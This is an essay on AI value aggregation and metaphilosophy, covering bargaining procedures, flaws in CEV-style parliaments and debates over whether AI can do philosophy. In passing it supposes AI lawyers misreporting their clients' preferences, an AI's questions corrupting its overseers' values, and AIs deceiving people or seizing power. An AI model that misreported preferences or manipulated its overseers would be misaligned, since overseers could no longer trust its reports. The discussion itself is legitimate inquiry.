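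In the first round, each person bargains as if everyone else already lived exactly as that person wants, and so gains nothing by controlling them. The parties bargain on these modified utilities, with death as the disagreement point. The procedure then calculates what the result is worth to each person under their true utilities. Those values become the disagreement point for a second bargain, which uses the true utilities.

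In a hypothetical example, ten people share a world, and nine of them would like the tenth to live by their moral code.

| Outcome | Each of the nine | The tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies | 0 | 0 |
| The tenth lives freely | 10 | 10 |
| The tenth lives by the code | 14 | 3 |

Under one-stage Nash bargaining, he would have to live by the code, because the Nash product is about 62 billion with the code (14⁹ × 3) and 10 billion without it (10⁹ × 10). Allowing a lottery between the two outcomes doesn't help him, since the product is still highest when the code is certain. Under one-stage Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining with lotteries, he would face about a 29 percent chance of living by the code.

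In the first round of the two-stage version, each of the nine has a modified utility of 14 whatever happens, because it is calculated as if the tenth obeys. The outcomes therefore differ only in his own utility, and 14⁹ × 10 is larger than 14⁹ × 3, so he lives freely. Under the true utilities, that result is worth 10 to everyone, and it becomes the new disagreement point. The code would leave him 7 points worse off than that, so he refuses it and stays free.

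The second round still allows trades. If the nine could offer him enough to make living by the code worth 11 to him, and each of them still kept 13, everyone would gain and the deal would go through.

### What the bargain leaves unsolved

All of this assumes that the AI knows what outcomes are really worth to people, who have good reason to lie about it. Kosoy suggested giving each person an AI lawyer, so that clever negotiators would have no advantage. Dai replied that the lawyer would have the same incentive to lie as its client. It could rule out outcomes the client would accept by claiming that the client considers them worse than death.

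In the one-stage version of the example, the tenth person's lawyer could report that life under the code is worth −100 to him, and he would go free. But if the lawyers for the nine also reported −100 for a world in which he is free, neither outcome, nor any lottery between them, would beat death for everyone. Dai concluded that the chance of everyone dying could not be zero in such a game. The two-stage version defeats this lie by the nine because its first round does not count how they feel about the tenth person's life, but they could still lie about what they need in their own lives.

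Kosoy agreed that the lawyers were not a very satisfactory solution. She suggested that an AI might instead inspect uploaded minds, use perfect lie detectors, or learn from records made before anyone had a reason to deceive it. She wondered whether a lie detector could catch people who had deceived themselves. Most known incentives for honesty rely on money, which she did not think would work here.

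Another commenter found a gap in the repair. Someone might want an experience that contains a full simulation of another person's suffering. The first round lets each person control their own experience, and the victim would be part of that experience. Kosoy hoped that a theory she was developing, about how computations exist in the physical world, would rule this out, but said it was too early to tell.

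The parties to the bargain are the people alive when the AI launches, and in the mathematical ideal they decide the outcome permanently. Future people count only as far as the parties care about them. If a tenth of the parties refuse to share power with later generations, they keep roughly a tenth of the power forever. Kosoy thought this was acceptable in exchange for their consent. But it also locks in the distribution of power before anyone has done the thinking Dai wants done first.

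Dai also thought that private utopias might waste almost all of the future's potential value. He guessed that Kosoy's lower bound lies about midway between paperclips and a true utopia on a logarithmic scale. If paperclips are worth 1 unit and the best possible future is worth 10³⁰, the logarithmic midpoint is 10¹⁵, which is a quadrillion times better than paperclips but only a quadrillionth of the best future. Utilitarians add up value on a linear scale, so Dai expected them to be almost as disappointed by this outcome as by paperclips.

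Kosoy answered that she is not a utilitarian and neither are the vast majority of people. Disappointing an imaginary utilitarian bothered her about as much as disappointing an imaginary paperclip maximizer. She expected a utilitarian superintelligence to kill her and everyone she loves, because it could turn their atoms into happier minds. She wanted an outcome acceptable to her, nearly everyone else and the key stakeholders. By acceptable, she meant much better than paperclips and good enough that a war to improve it would not be worthwhile.

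Dai isn't a utilitarian either. He said he doesn't know what his values are or should be, but he gives significant credence to something close to utilitarianism. He wants to arrange the world so that it won't be a huge disappointment, whatever he eventually concludes about his values. Kosoy replied that if most people turned out to be utilitarians, aggregation would produce a universe that was pretty good for utilitarians. Dai asked what would happen if she turned out to be a utilitarian and most people did not, or if most people would have become utilitarians without AI, and AI prevented it.

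Her answer works well for people who know roughly what they value and share those values with most others, but less well for anyone who expects their values to change. A bargain could give Dai part of the universe in which to keep thinking, but it couldn't return resources that other people had already used up.

### A few fanatics in the parliament

Like Kosoy's bargain, a version of CEV that settles disagreements with a parliament runs into trouble with cruel preferences. Thomas Cederborg, a researcher who studies what goals an AI should have, describes this serious flaw in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023). Cederborg assumes that each person has a delegate who perfectly represents that person's improved wishes. As in Newberry and Ord's model, the delegates bargain as if a lottery will decide the vote, although it won't.

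Suppose that a tiny number of fanatics want the AI to hurt all heretics as much as possible. Their delegates plan to vote for the worst punishment the AI can devise, and the other delegates must act as if that vote might win. The fanatics' delegates offer to settle for a lesser punishment if the others will vote for it too. Say, for illustration, that the fanatics hold one seat in a million and the worst punishment does a trillion units of harm. The other delegates must then treat the vote as a lottery with an expected harm of a million units, so they should accept any certain punishment that does less harm than that. The lesser punishment can therefore be dreadful, as long as the AI can devise something far worse.

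Cederborg proposes that the AI ignore a preference about a person unless it expresses concern for her well-being or she approves of counting it. Kosoy's first round is stricter because it sets aside both kind and cruel wishes about other people, though the second round can bring them back.

Yudkowsky accepted the criticism in a note added to a reference page on CEV. The note, quoted in a review of *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, says that the imaginary lottery gives "potentially fatal" power to agents who sincerely want to do the opposite of what others want. According to Cederborg, nobody had noticed the flaw for over a decade. That is good evidence for Dai's general worry, because able people had discussed the parliament for years.

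One skeptic thinks the problem is unlikely to matter in practice, partly because true fanatics are rare and so have few votes. But rarity alone gives little protection, because an AI that can devise a punishment a thousand times worse offsets a thousandfold drop in the fanatics' votes. The skeptic's stronger reason is that minds designed for welfare might be capable of about as much happiness as suffering, which would limit how far the threat of pain could outweigh everything else.

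It is also unclear how rare such views are. Dai puzzled over a survey in which, if he read it correctly, a quarter of respondents in China thought at least 58 percent of all people deserve eternal unbearable pain. Results were similar in three other countries. He suspected a mix-up or careless answers. Also, people who say someone deserves pain may not want an AI to inflict it.

Cederborg's *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025) extends the criticism to any AI that does what a group wants. Unlike Dai's objection, his holds even if everyone's wishes have been perfectly improved. Better philosophy might help people find such flaws sooner, but they would still need a safe rule.

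Dai (2014) had noticed a different oddity in vote trading years earlier. *Is the potential astronomical waste in our universe too small to care about?* considers delegates who trade votes across hypothetical universes with different limits on computation. Delegates who care about the total amount of value have the most at stake in the largest universes, so they would trade votes in small universes for votes in large ones. If our universe turns out to be small, they will have already traded away their influence over it, and the parliament will pay less attention to wasted potential.

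### Whether good institutions could be enough

William MacAskill uses the word "viatopia" for a state of society from which people are likely to reach a very good future, even if they don't yet know what that future looks like. Proposals for achieving viatopia include helping people reflect on their values and organizing public deliberation so that better arguments win over time.

Dai's comments on these proposals are among his bleakest. He writes that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, and that the vast majority seem to lack both the raw cognitive capacity and the philosophical tradition needed to reflect well. He expects AI to make this worse, or at least not to improve it enough. To him, solving these problems seems to require "some kind of breakthrough in metaphilosophy" that is so convincing that everyone ends up agreeing with it. This is much stronger than his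 2019 wording, although he also asked whether anyone had other ideas. He suspects that the status game may be even harder to fix, because people lose status by admitting that they play it.

Dai's doubts about public deliberation don't increase his trust in the few people who oversee AI. Rohin Shah was more willing to rely on them. In their 2019 exchange, Shah said he would be "quite afraid" of a democracy defined by end users with powerful AI systems, even if nobody's values had been corrupted, and he assumed Dai would be too. He hoped the overseers would hold most of the power and that broader governance would stop users from seriously harming one another.

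The research organization Forethought interviewed Dai in June 2026 and asked whether a good future requires people to converge in philosophy or whether well-designed institutions would be enough. In another Forethought interview, *Liberalism Forever*, the guests are much more hopeful about institutions than Dai is. They start from the hypothesis that free markets and democratic government may already hold most of the answers for governing the far future. They argue that most of the standard arguments for both still hold under advanced AI, explosive growth and space settlement, and that several get stronger. They would rather improve institutions at the margin than design an end state, and they think viatopia and the long reflection sound liberal but could become illiberal in practice.

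That danger is real for any plan that makes everyone wait for thousands of years, because someone would have to enforce the wait. But people have mostly used markets and elections to make decisions they could later revise, so the record of those institutions is weaker evidence of how well they would permanently divide the universe's resources.

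## Leaving philosophy for later, or doubting that it can be solved

People could put off the hard philosophy until they have better tools for it, as long as they can still revise their decisions. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, Dai describes the views of four people he knows who have thought about the problem, drawing mostly on private conversations. One expects the first AI with human-level generality to gain a big lead over its rivals and, if it is aligned, to quickly work out how to upload human minds, which could then answer the philosophical questions. Another has an unpublished idea for making AIs good at philosophy and is pretty sure it will work, but is too busy to write it up. A third mostly works on other AI problems and keeps metaphilosophy in the back of their mind. The fourth thinks the subject is important and neglected, but feels better suited to working on making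 AIs do what their users intend. Dai thinks this is far from having the problem under control.

### Waiting for AI's help

In his 2019 exchange with Dai, Rohin Shah argued that a corrigible AI and its overseers could work on metaphilosophy together. He reasoned that anything people can do about the problem today should be easier with such an AI. Dai doubted that the AI would help much unless people had already made progress themselves.

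Shah thought this could mean two things. One is that metaphilosophy is so hard that even AI can't help, but that would be true whether or not anyone works on it now, so it isn't a reason to start. The other is that AI won't be able to help because people haven't tried, and Shah saw no argument for that. People could tell the AI that they care about the problem and had put it off because other things were more urgent.

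Dai's claim makes more sense if it is about being able to judge help with philosophy. Someone who can't tell a valid proof from an invalid one gets little from a brilliant mathematics tutor who is sometimes wrong. Early work on metaphilosophy might teach people to tell good philosophical arguments from bad ones.

They also disagreed about how AI would affect the pace of philosophy relative to technology. Shah pointed out that technology may well advance faster than philosophy with or without AI, so what matters is whether AI widens the gap. He suspected AI might narrow it, because animals manage a little technology but no philosophy, and humans are only just capable of philosophy, so there may be more room to improve at philosophy. He called these intuitions "extremely fragile and probably wrong".

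Dai expected the gap between philosophical and technical progress to widen. The obvious way to speed up philosophy is to train a model on human philosophy. He considers this risky, so people must either take the risk or let philosophy fall behind. Developers may also neglect philosophical ability because customers pay more for technical ability.

In later comments on the EA Forum, Dai described something like that neglect. Six years after he published a list of alignment problems for philosophers, he knew of no concrete work that had come from it, and could name only one philosopher, Amanda Askell, working in alignment or closely with alignment researchers. He compared this to building a particle collider with engineers and no physicists, and thought it was worse in one way, because physicists at least have settled physics to teach the engineers. He allowed that companies might have a reason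 to keep philosophers out, since professional ethicists have a poor record in medicine. His example was the opposition to trials that would have deliberately infected volunteers with Covid.

The other obstacle was value corruption, as Dai had warned that an AI's questions could change its overseer's values. Shah replied that a dangerous question would presumably also corrupt someone who thought of it unaided. He suggested that the AI could first help people develop a theory of value corruption, and hold back any risky questions until the theory was finished. He treated deliberate manipulation as a separate problem, mostly about incentives, which policy might solve.

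But a theory of value corruption has to distinguish arguments that improve someone's values from arguments that merely change them. Dai thought an AI would need a fairly good solution to metaphilosophy to tell good arguments from persuasive ones. So Shah's plan postpones some of the hard philosophy but still requires some of it early.

In practice they were closer than this suggests. Dai did not object to people working on corrigible AI. He objected to a draft newsletter item in which Shah was most optimistic that this approach would "just work", because it might discourage people from examining other approaches. In the same draft, Shah wrote that almost nobody was working on the problem and it could benefit from more thought.

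### Grading philosophy that is better than one's own

*Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), a guest post for Forethought by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, updates the case for AI's help. The blogger sees about a 60 percent chance that people could, in principle, build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions, and thinks that even AIs that fell short would probably come closer than humans. The blogger's impression, which is not based on a test, is that current models are worse at philosophy than doctoral students in the field but better than most undergraduates.

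Part of the case rests on an analogy with evolution, which selected humans for reproduction and gave them some philosophical ability as a by-product. Developers could aim for that ability directly, or it might come with general intelligence anyway. Bentham's Bulldog doesn't count on the second possibility, because careful reasoning might only make an AI's beliefs consistent. An AI with the wrong starting points could then stay wrong forever, like the utility maximizer with a faulty prior in Dai's 2010 post. In a reply under *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, Dai calls it "very risky" to depend on language models being good at philosophy by default.

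Bentham's Bulldog therefore describes two ways to build the ability deliberately. One is to train successive generations of AIs. People can usually recognize better philosophy than they can produce, so human philosophers could grade AIs and train them until they were somewhat better than the philosophers. Those AIs would grade the next generation, and so on. The graders would mainly judge the quality of the reasoning, although a sufficiently absurd conclusion would still count against an AI.

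The other comes from the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would build several superintelligent AIs with different habits of reasoning. One might give more weight to intuitions about particular cases, and another to simple general principles. The developers would find out which AIs did best at forecasting, science and mathematics, where they could check the answers, and then trust those AIs on questions whose answers they couldn't check.

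Computers can check an AI's mathematical proofs, so nobody has to trust its judgment. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, with the company's AI, Claude. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain a language for computer-checked proofs and its main library, certified the proof after a computer checked every step. If the same general ability serves mathematics and ethics, this success is encouraging for AI philosophy too. But the proof can't show that it does, and no program can check an argument that insects matter morally.

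Shulman's plan has the same difficulty. Suppose that two AIs forecast and prove theorems equally well, but one thinks a huge population of barely happy people is better than a small population of very happy ones, and the other disagrees. Their scores are no reason to prefer either one. Bentham's Bulldog suggests mixing the views of the best AIs, so that the future doesn't depend on one AI's quirks. This is still value aggregation, with AIs in place of people, and it needs weights as the moral parliament does.

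The ladder depends on the graders at the bottom, and Dai thinks that humans "often can't recognize good philosophy". His evidence is Newcomb's problem. Someone can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and a clear box holding $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected them to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, people who take only the closed box get $990,000 on average, and people who take both get $11,000. Those who favor taking both answer that the $1 million is already there or not, so taking both always yields $1,000 more.

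Dai counts the popularity of two-boxing among professional philosophers as a failure. Many of them would say the same of one-boxing, so his example supports only the weaker conclusion that experts who know all the arguments still disagree about which reasoning is good. If each camp trained an AI, each would probably think the other's AI reasoned worse.

In an interview on handing important decisions to AI, Forethought's Fin Moorhouse was also skeptical that AIs could grade their successors as well as the plan requires. The conversation also covered the danger that rejecting moral conclusions because they look weird to humans could lock in something mediocre. Graders run this risk when they mark an AI down for absurd conclusions. An AI that put insect welfare above human welfare might be mistaken, or it might have noticed something its graders had missed.

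### Whether there is a right method

Connor Leahy, who was then running an AI safety company, questioned whether people can do philosophy well or badly, which everyone discussed so far assumes. In a 2023 comment on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, he found it plausible that there is no correct metaphilosophy, just as there are no correct preferences, and that people make things up from their instincts and surroundings.

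Leahy still thought some philosophy was better than other philosophy, just as some methods of training neural networks work better than others on the problems people care about, though none is best for every problem. He expected good philosophy to make people more capable, and thought humans were very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning without regular contact with reality. He said building a company had taught him more about his own values than reading or thinking could have in the same time. Dai asked which philosophical questions this would clarify and who had succeeded that way before. Leahy answered mainly from his own experience, and compared the work to the particle accelerators and telescopes that physicists need to test their theories.

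The comparison has a weakness. A company's failure may show that its founder misjudged people or markets, but many companies have succeeded while acting on mistaken moral views.

Dai accepted that there might be no correct method, an idea he had considered himself and wished more people would study. Another commenter argued that this would make the work more urgent, because an AI can't discover the right way to do philosophy for people if no right way exists. People would have to decide which methods they endorse before handing the questions to agents smarter than themselves, and ordinary alignment research doesn't seem to help them do this. Leahy called this "not an unreasonable position". He thought better global coordination was the best way to reach such a decision, and that the world first needed to gain time for it.

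One commenter suspected that Dai overestimates the difficulty of metaphilosophy because he mistakes indecision for uncertainty. An engineer who doesn't know whether a bridge will hold is uncertain, and a measurement would help, whereas someone torn between medicine and music may know every relevant fact and still have to choose. On this view, no further discovery will show whether the philosophers who use concepts such as "objective reasons" or those who reject them are right, so a person has to choose between the two ways of doing philosophy.

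The commenter was therefore fairly relaxed about training AIs to do philosophy. Prominent alignment researchers in effective altruism mostly reason the way the commenter prefers, without assuming objective moral facts, so the commenter expected to be satisfied if those researchers labeled the training data and the rest of alignment went well. But people who believe in objective reasons would see this as building an error into the AI, and they would have had no say in it. Diagnosing Dai as undecided also requires already believing that the question has no objective answer, which Dai doesn't claim to know. The commenter shared Dai's other main worry, that AI could worsen or exploit human weaknesses in philosophy.

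Other commenters doubted that philosophy needs its own theory. One defined philosophy as whatever lacks agreed criteria for success, so it may be an accidental collection of subjects. The commenter proposed first developing a mathematical theory of agents, then using it to model agents who reason about philosophical questions. In the meantime, an informal standard might do, under which an answer is good if it still seems intuitive, consistent and simple after enough reflection. But it's hard to know how much reflection is enough, because in Dai's Turing machine picture an observer can't tell when the machine has given its last answer.

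Another commenter was not worried that improving philosophy seems circular because it requires philosophy. Programmers use an early version of a compiler, a program that translates code for a computer, to build the next version, and the commenter thought philosophers might improve their methods the same way. The commenter also saw philosophy as a social activity to study like any other. Dai replied that he mainly wants to know how philosophical reasoning ought to work. He hopes for a theory that many people would find convincing enough to trust an AI that followed it, and said he would take whatever he could get, even if it had no simple foundation. Programmers also have a safeguard that the compiler analogy leaves out, since they can test a new compiler on programs whose correct results they already know.

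### Acting only on well-understood values

An AI might also avoid acting on unanswered questions. A commenter on Dai's 2021 post about status games proposed that AIs optimize only within the scope of values people understand relatively well, and avoid strange or controversial situations. The proposal responds to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people want once someone optimizes it hard. For example, when a school rewards test scores, the scores rise at first, and eventually lessons cover only what is on the test.

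In the proposal, the strength of this caution is adjustable. At the maximum the AI does nothing, and at the minimum it pursues its current idea of the good without limit, which is the danger people fear from AI in the first place. People would keep the caution high during a long reflection and lower it as they came to understand their values. Errors in the AI's present values would then matter little in the long run, though humanity might forgo astronomical amounts of value while it waited.

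This answers much of Dai's fear of lock-in. He called it interesting and novel but remained skeptical. The commenter had given the preference for lower existential risk as an example of a well-understood value. Dai replied that it isn't well understood if existential risk includes value corruption, premature lock-in and other decisions that depend on hard philosophical questions. For example, if people could edit their own motivations to become less violent, war would be less likely, but some would call the editing value corruption on a vast scale. A cautious AI would have to know whether editing counts as a safety measure or as one of the strange situations it should avoid. Refusing to help would also be a decision, and people might die as a result.

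### Philosophy's own record

Richard Ngo, an independent researcher who used to work at DeepMind and OpenAI, thinks people need broad rules of thumb as well as precise reasoning about outcomes, because they can't foresee all the effects of their actions. He argues that Dai's interim aim of keeping options open leads to roughly what classical liberals already want, which is to oppose expansionist powers, uphold democracy, protect free speech and encourage economic growth. Ngo doesn't think this overlap is a coincidence, since people can reach good rules of thumb from many different starting points.

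Dai fears that people will commit too early to a detailed system of values. Ngo replies that intellectuals have historically been the most prone to this. He says elites tend to be the fervent believers in communism, libertarianism or religion, while many ordinary people take these doctrines less seriously even when they nominally accept them. He finds it very plausible that philosophy's risks outweigh its benefits and that the world therefore needs less of it.

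Dai distinguishes careful philosophical reasoning from the loose speculation that people have usually called philosophy. He admits that a little philosophical thinking may leave people worse off than none, and says he doesn't push random people into it. Ngo thinks Dai's argument relies too heavily on the word "careful". In his view, most academic analytic philosophy is bad, partly because of who enters each field. Most philosophers of religion, for example, believe in God. LessWrong might be a better model, but he says a leading figure there wasn't careful enough even about his main subject.

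A former philosophy graduate student replied to Dai that dogmatism helped people look impressive on the job market. The student also recalled one professor's cynical theory that authors should leave an interesting flaw in their own argument unmentioned, because reviewers would spot it, see an easy paper of their own in pointing it out, and recommend publication. This is only an anecdote, but it fits Dai's impression that decision theorists didn't try very hard to find flaws in their own ideas.

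Ngo asked for historical cases in which careful reasoning or its absence had made the biggest difference. Dai's examples of harm from careless thinking were social Darwinism, revolutions driven by flawed ideologies, and AI companies racing one another to save the world. He also gave two examples of careful reasoning helping: the idea that what is natural is not necessarily good, which has tempered a lot of bad moral philosophy, and the spread of moral uncertainty among AI researchers, who now rarely propose to give an AI the one true morality.

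Dai's most detailed case was China's attempt to move from monarchy to republic early in the twentieth century. An essay that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote under his direction blames vague Enlightenment ideas about natural rights for encouraging revolutionaries to adopt democratic forms without the institutions to support them. That argument depends on a guess about what gradual reform would have achieved. Dai's examples of philosophy doing harm are also easier to accept than his examples of it helping, and Ngo could cite most of the harmful ones for his own side. Social Darwinists, for example, thought they were reasoning carefully.

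### A problem without an end point

Dai counts philosophical difficulty as an additional reason to pause AI development, so his critics can ask when the pause would end. One worried that he had posed a problem too general for anyone to solve, and that people might then use the lack of a solution to justify policies with very large downsides, such as a pause. This critic wanted a much narrower project than finding a perfect answer to everything, and thought philosophy and politics together might secure 80 or 90 percent of the future's value far more easily than all of it, partly through trades between people with different moral views.

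Another commenter replied that the world needs a portfolio of approaches, and that metaphilosophy deserves at least one full-time researcher in case the others rest on a mistake. If researchers narrow the question too soon, they may fall back on the assumptions they had hoped to examine. The critic agreed that somebody should do some metaphilosophy. But employing one researcher is a much smaller sacrifice than halting an industry, and the reply does little to justify a halt.

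Shmi, who had accused Dai of a lack of imagination in 2019, offered him quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and electrically charged matter, as an example of success without secure foundations. A mathematical defect in the theory led Soviet physicists to reject the whole approach for years. Others found ways to calculate around the defect, and the theory became the most precise in physics while remaining mathematically inconsistent. Shmi strongly suspected that alignment could make similarly adequate progress without solving every philosophical problem. However, physicists knew their progress was adequate because experiments agreed with their predictions to many decimal places.

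Dai now asks less of philosophers. In his later comments on the EA Forum, he says he would rather the few available philosophers start with a limited task, making the hard problems understandable to AI researchers, decision-makers and the public. He doesn't necessarily want them to try to solve those problems directly.

Leahy had practical reasons to put metaphilosophy second. In 2023 he thought humanity might go extinct within five years unless it made rapid progress on regulation and AI safety, and he wanted legal limits on the computing power used to train AI. The extra time would help philosophy too. Dai replied, much as he had in 2021, that some futures with a narrowly aligned AI scared him more than extinction. Leahy thought such outcomes extremely unlikely and expected ordinary decent values to prevent most of them.

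Dai also saw a problem with how people argue for a pause. Most campaigners warn that AIs may deceive people or seize power, so governments would presumably lift the pause once researchers had solved that problem, or seemed to have solved it. The sooner they lifted it, the less time people would have to improve human judgment. Leahy granted that a pause wouldn't be a full solution, but thought it would give people a worthwhile amount of extra time. A pause that lasted until people understood philosophy as well as they understand mathematics would address Dai's concern, but nobody could say in advance whether that would take ten years or ten thousand.
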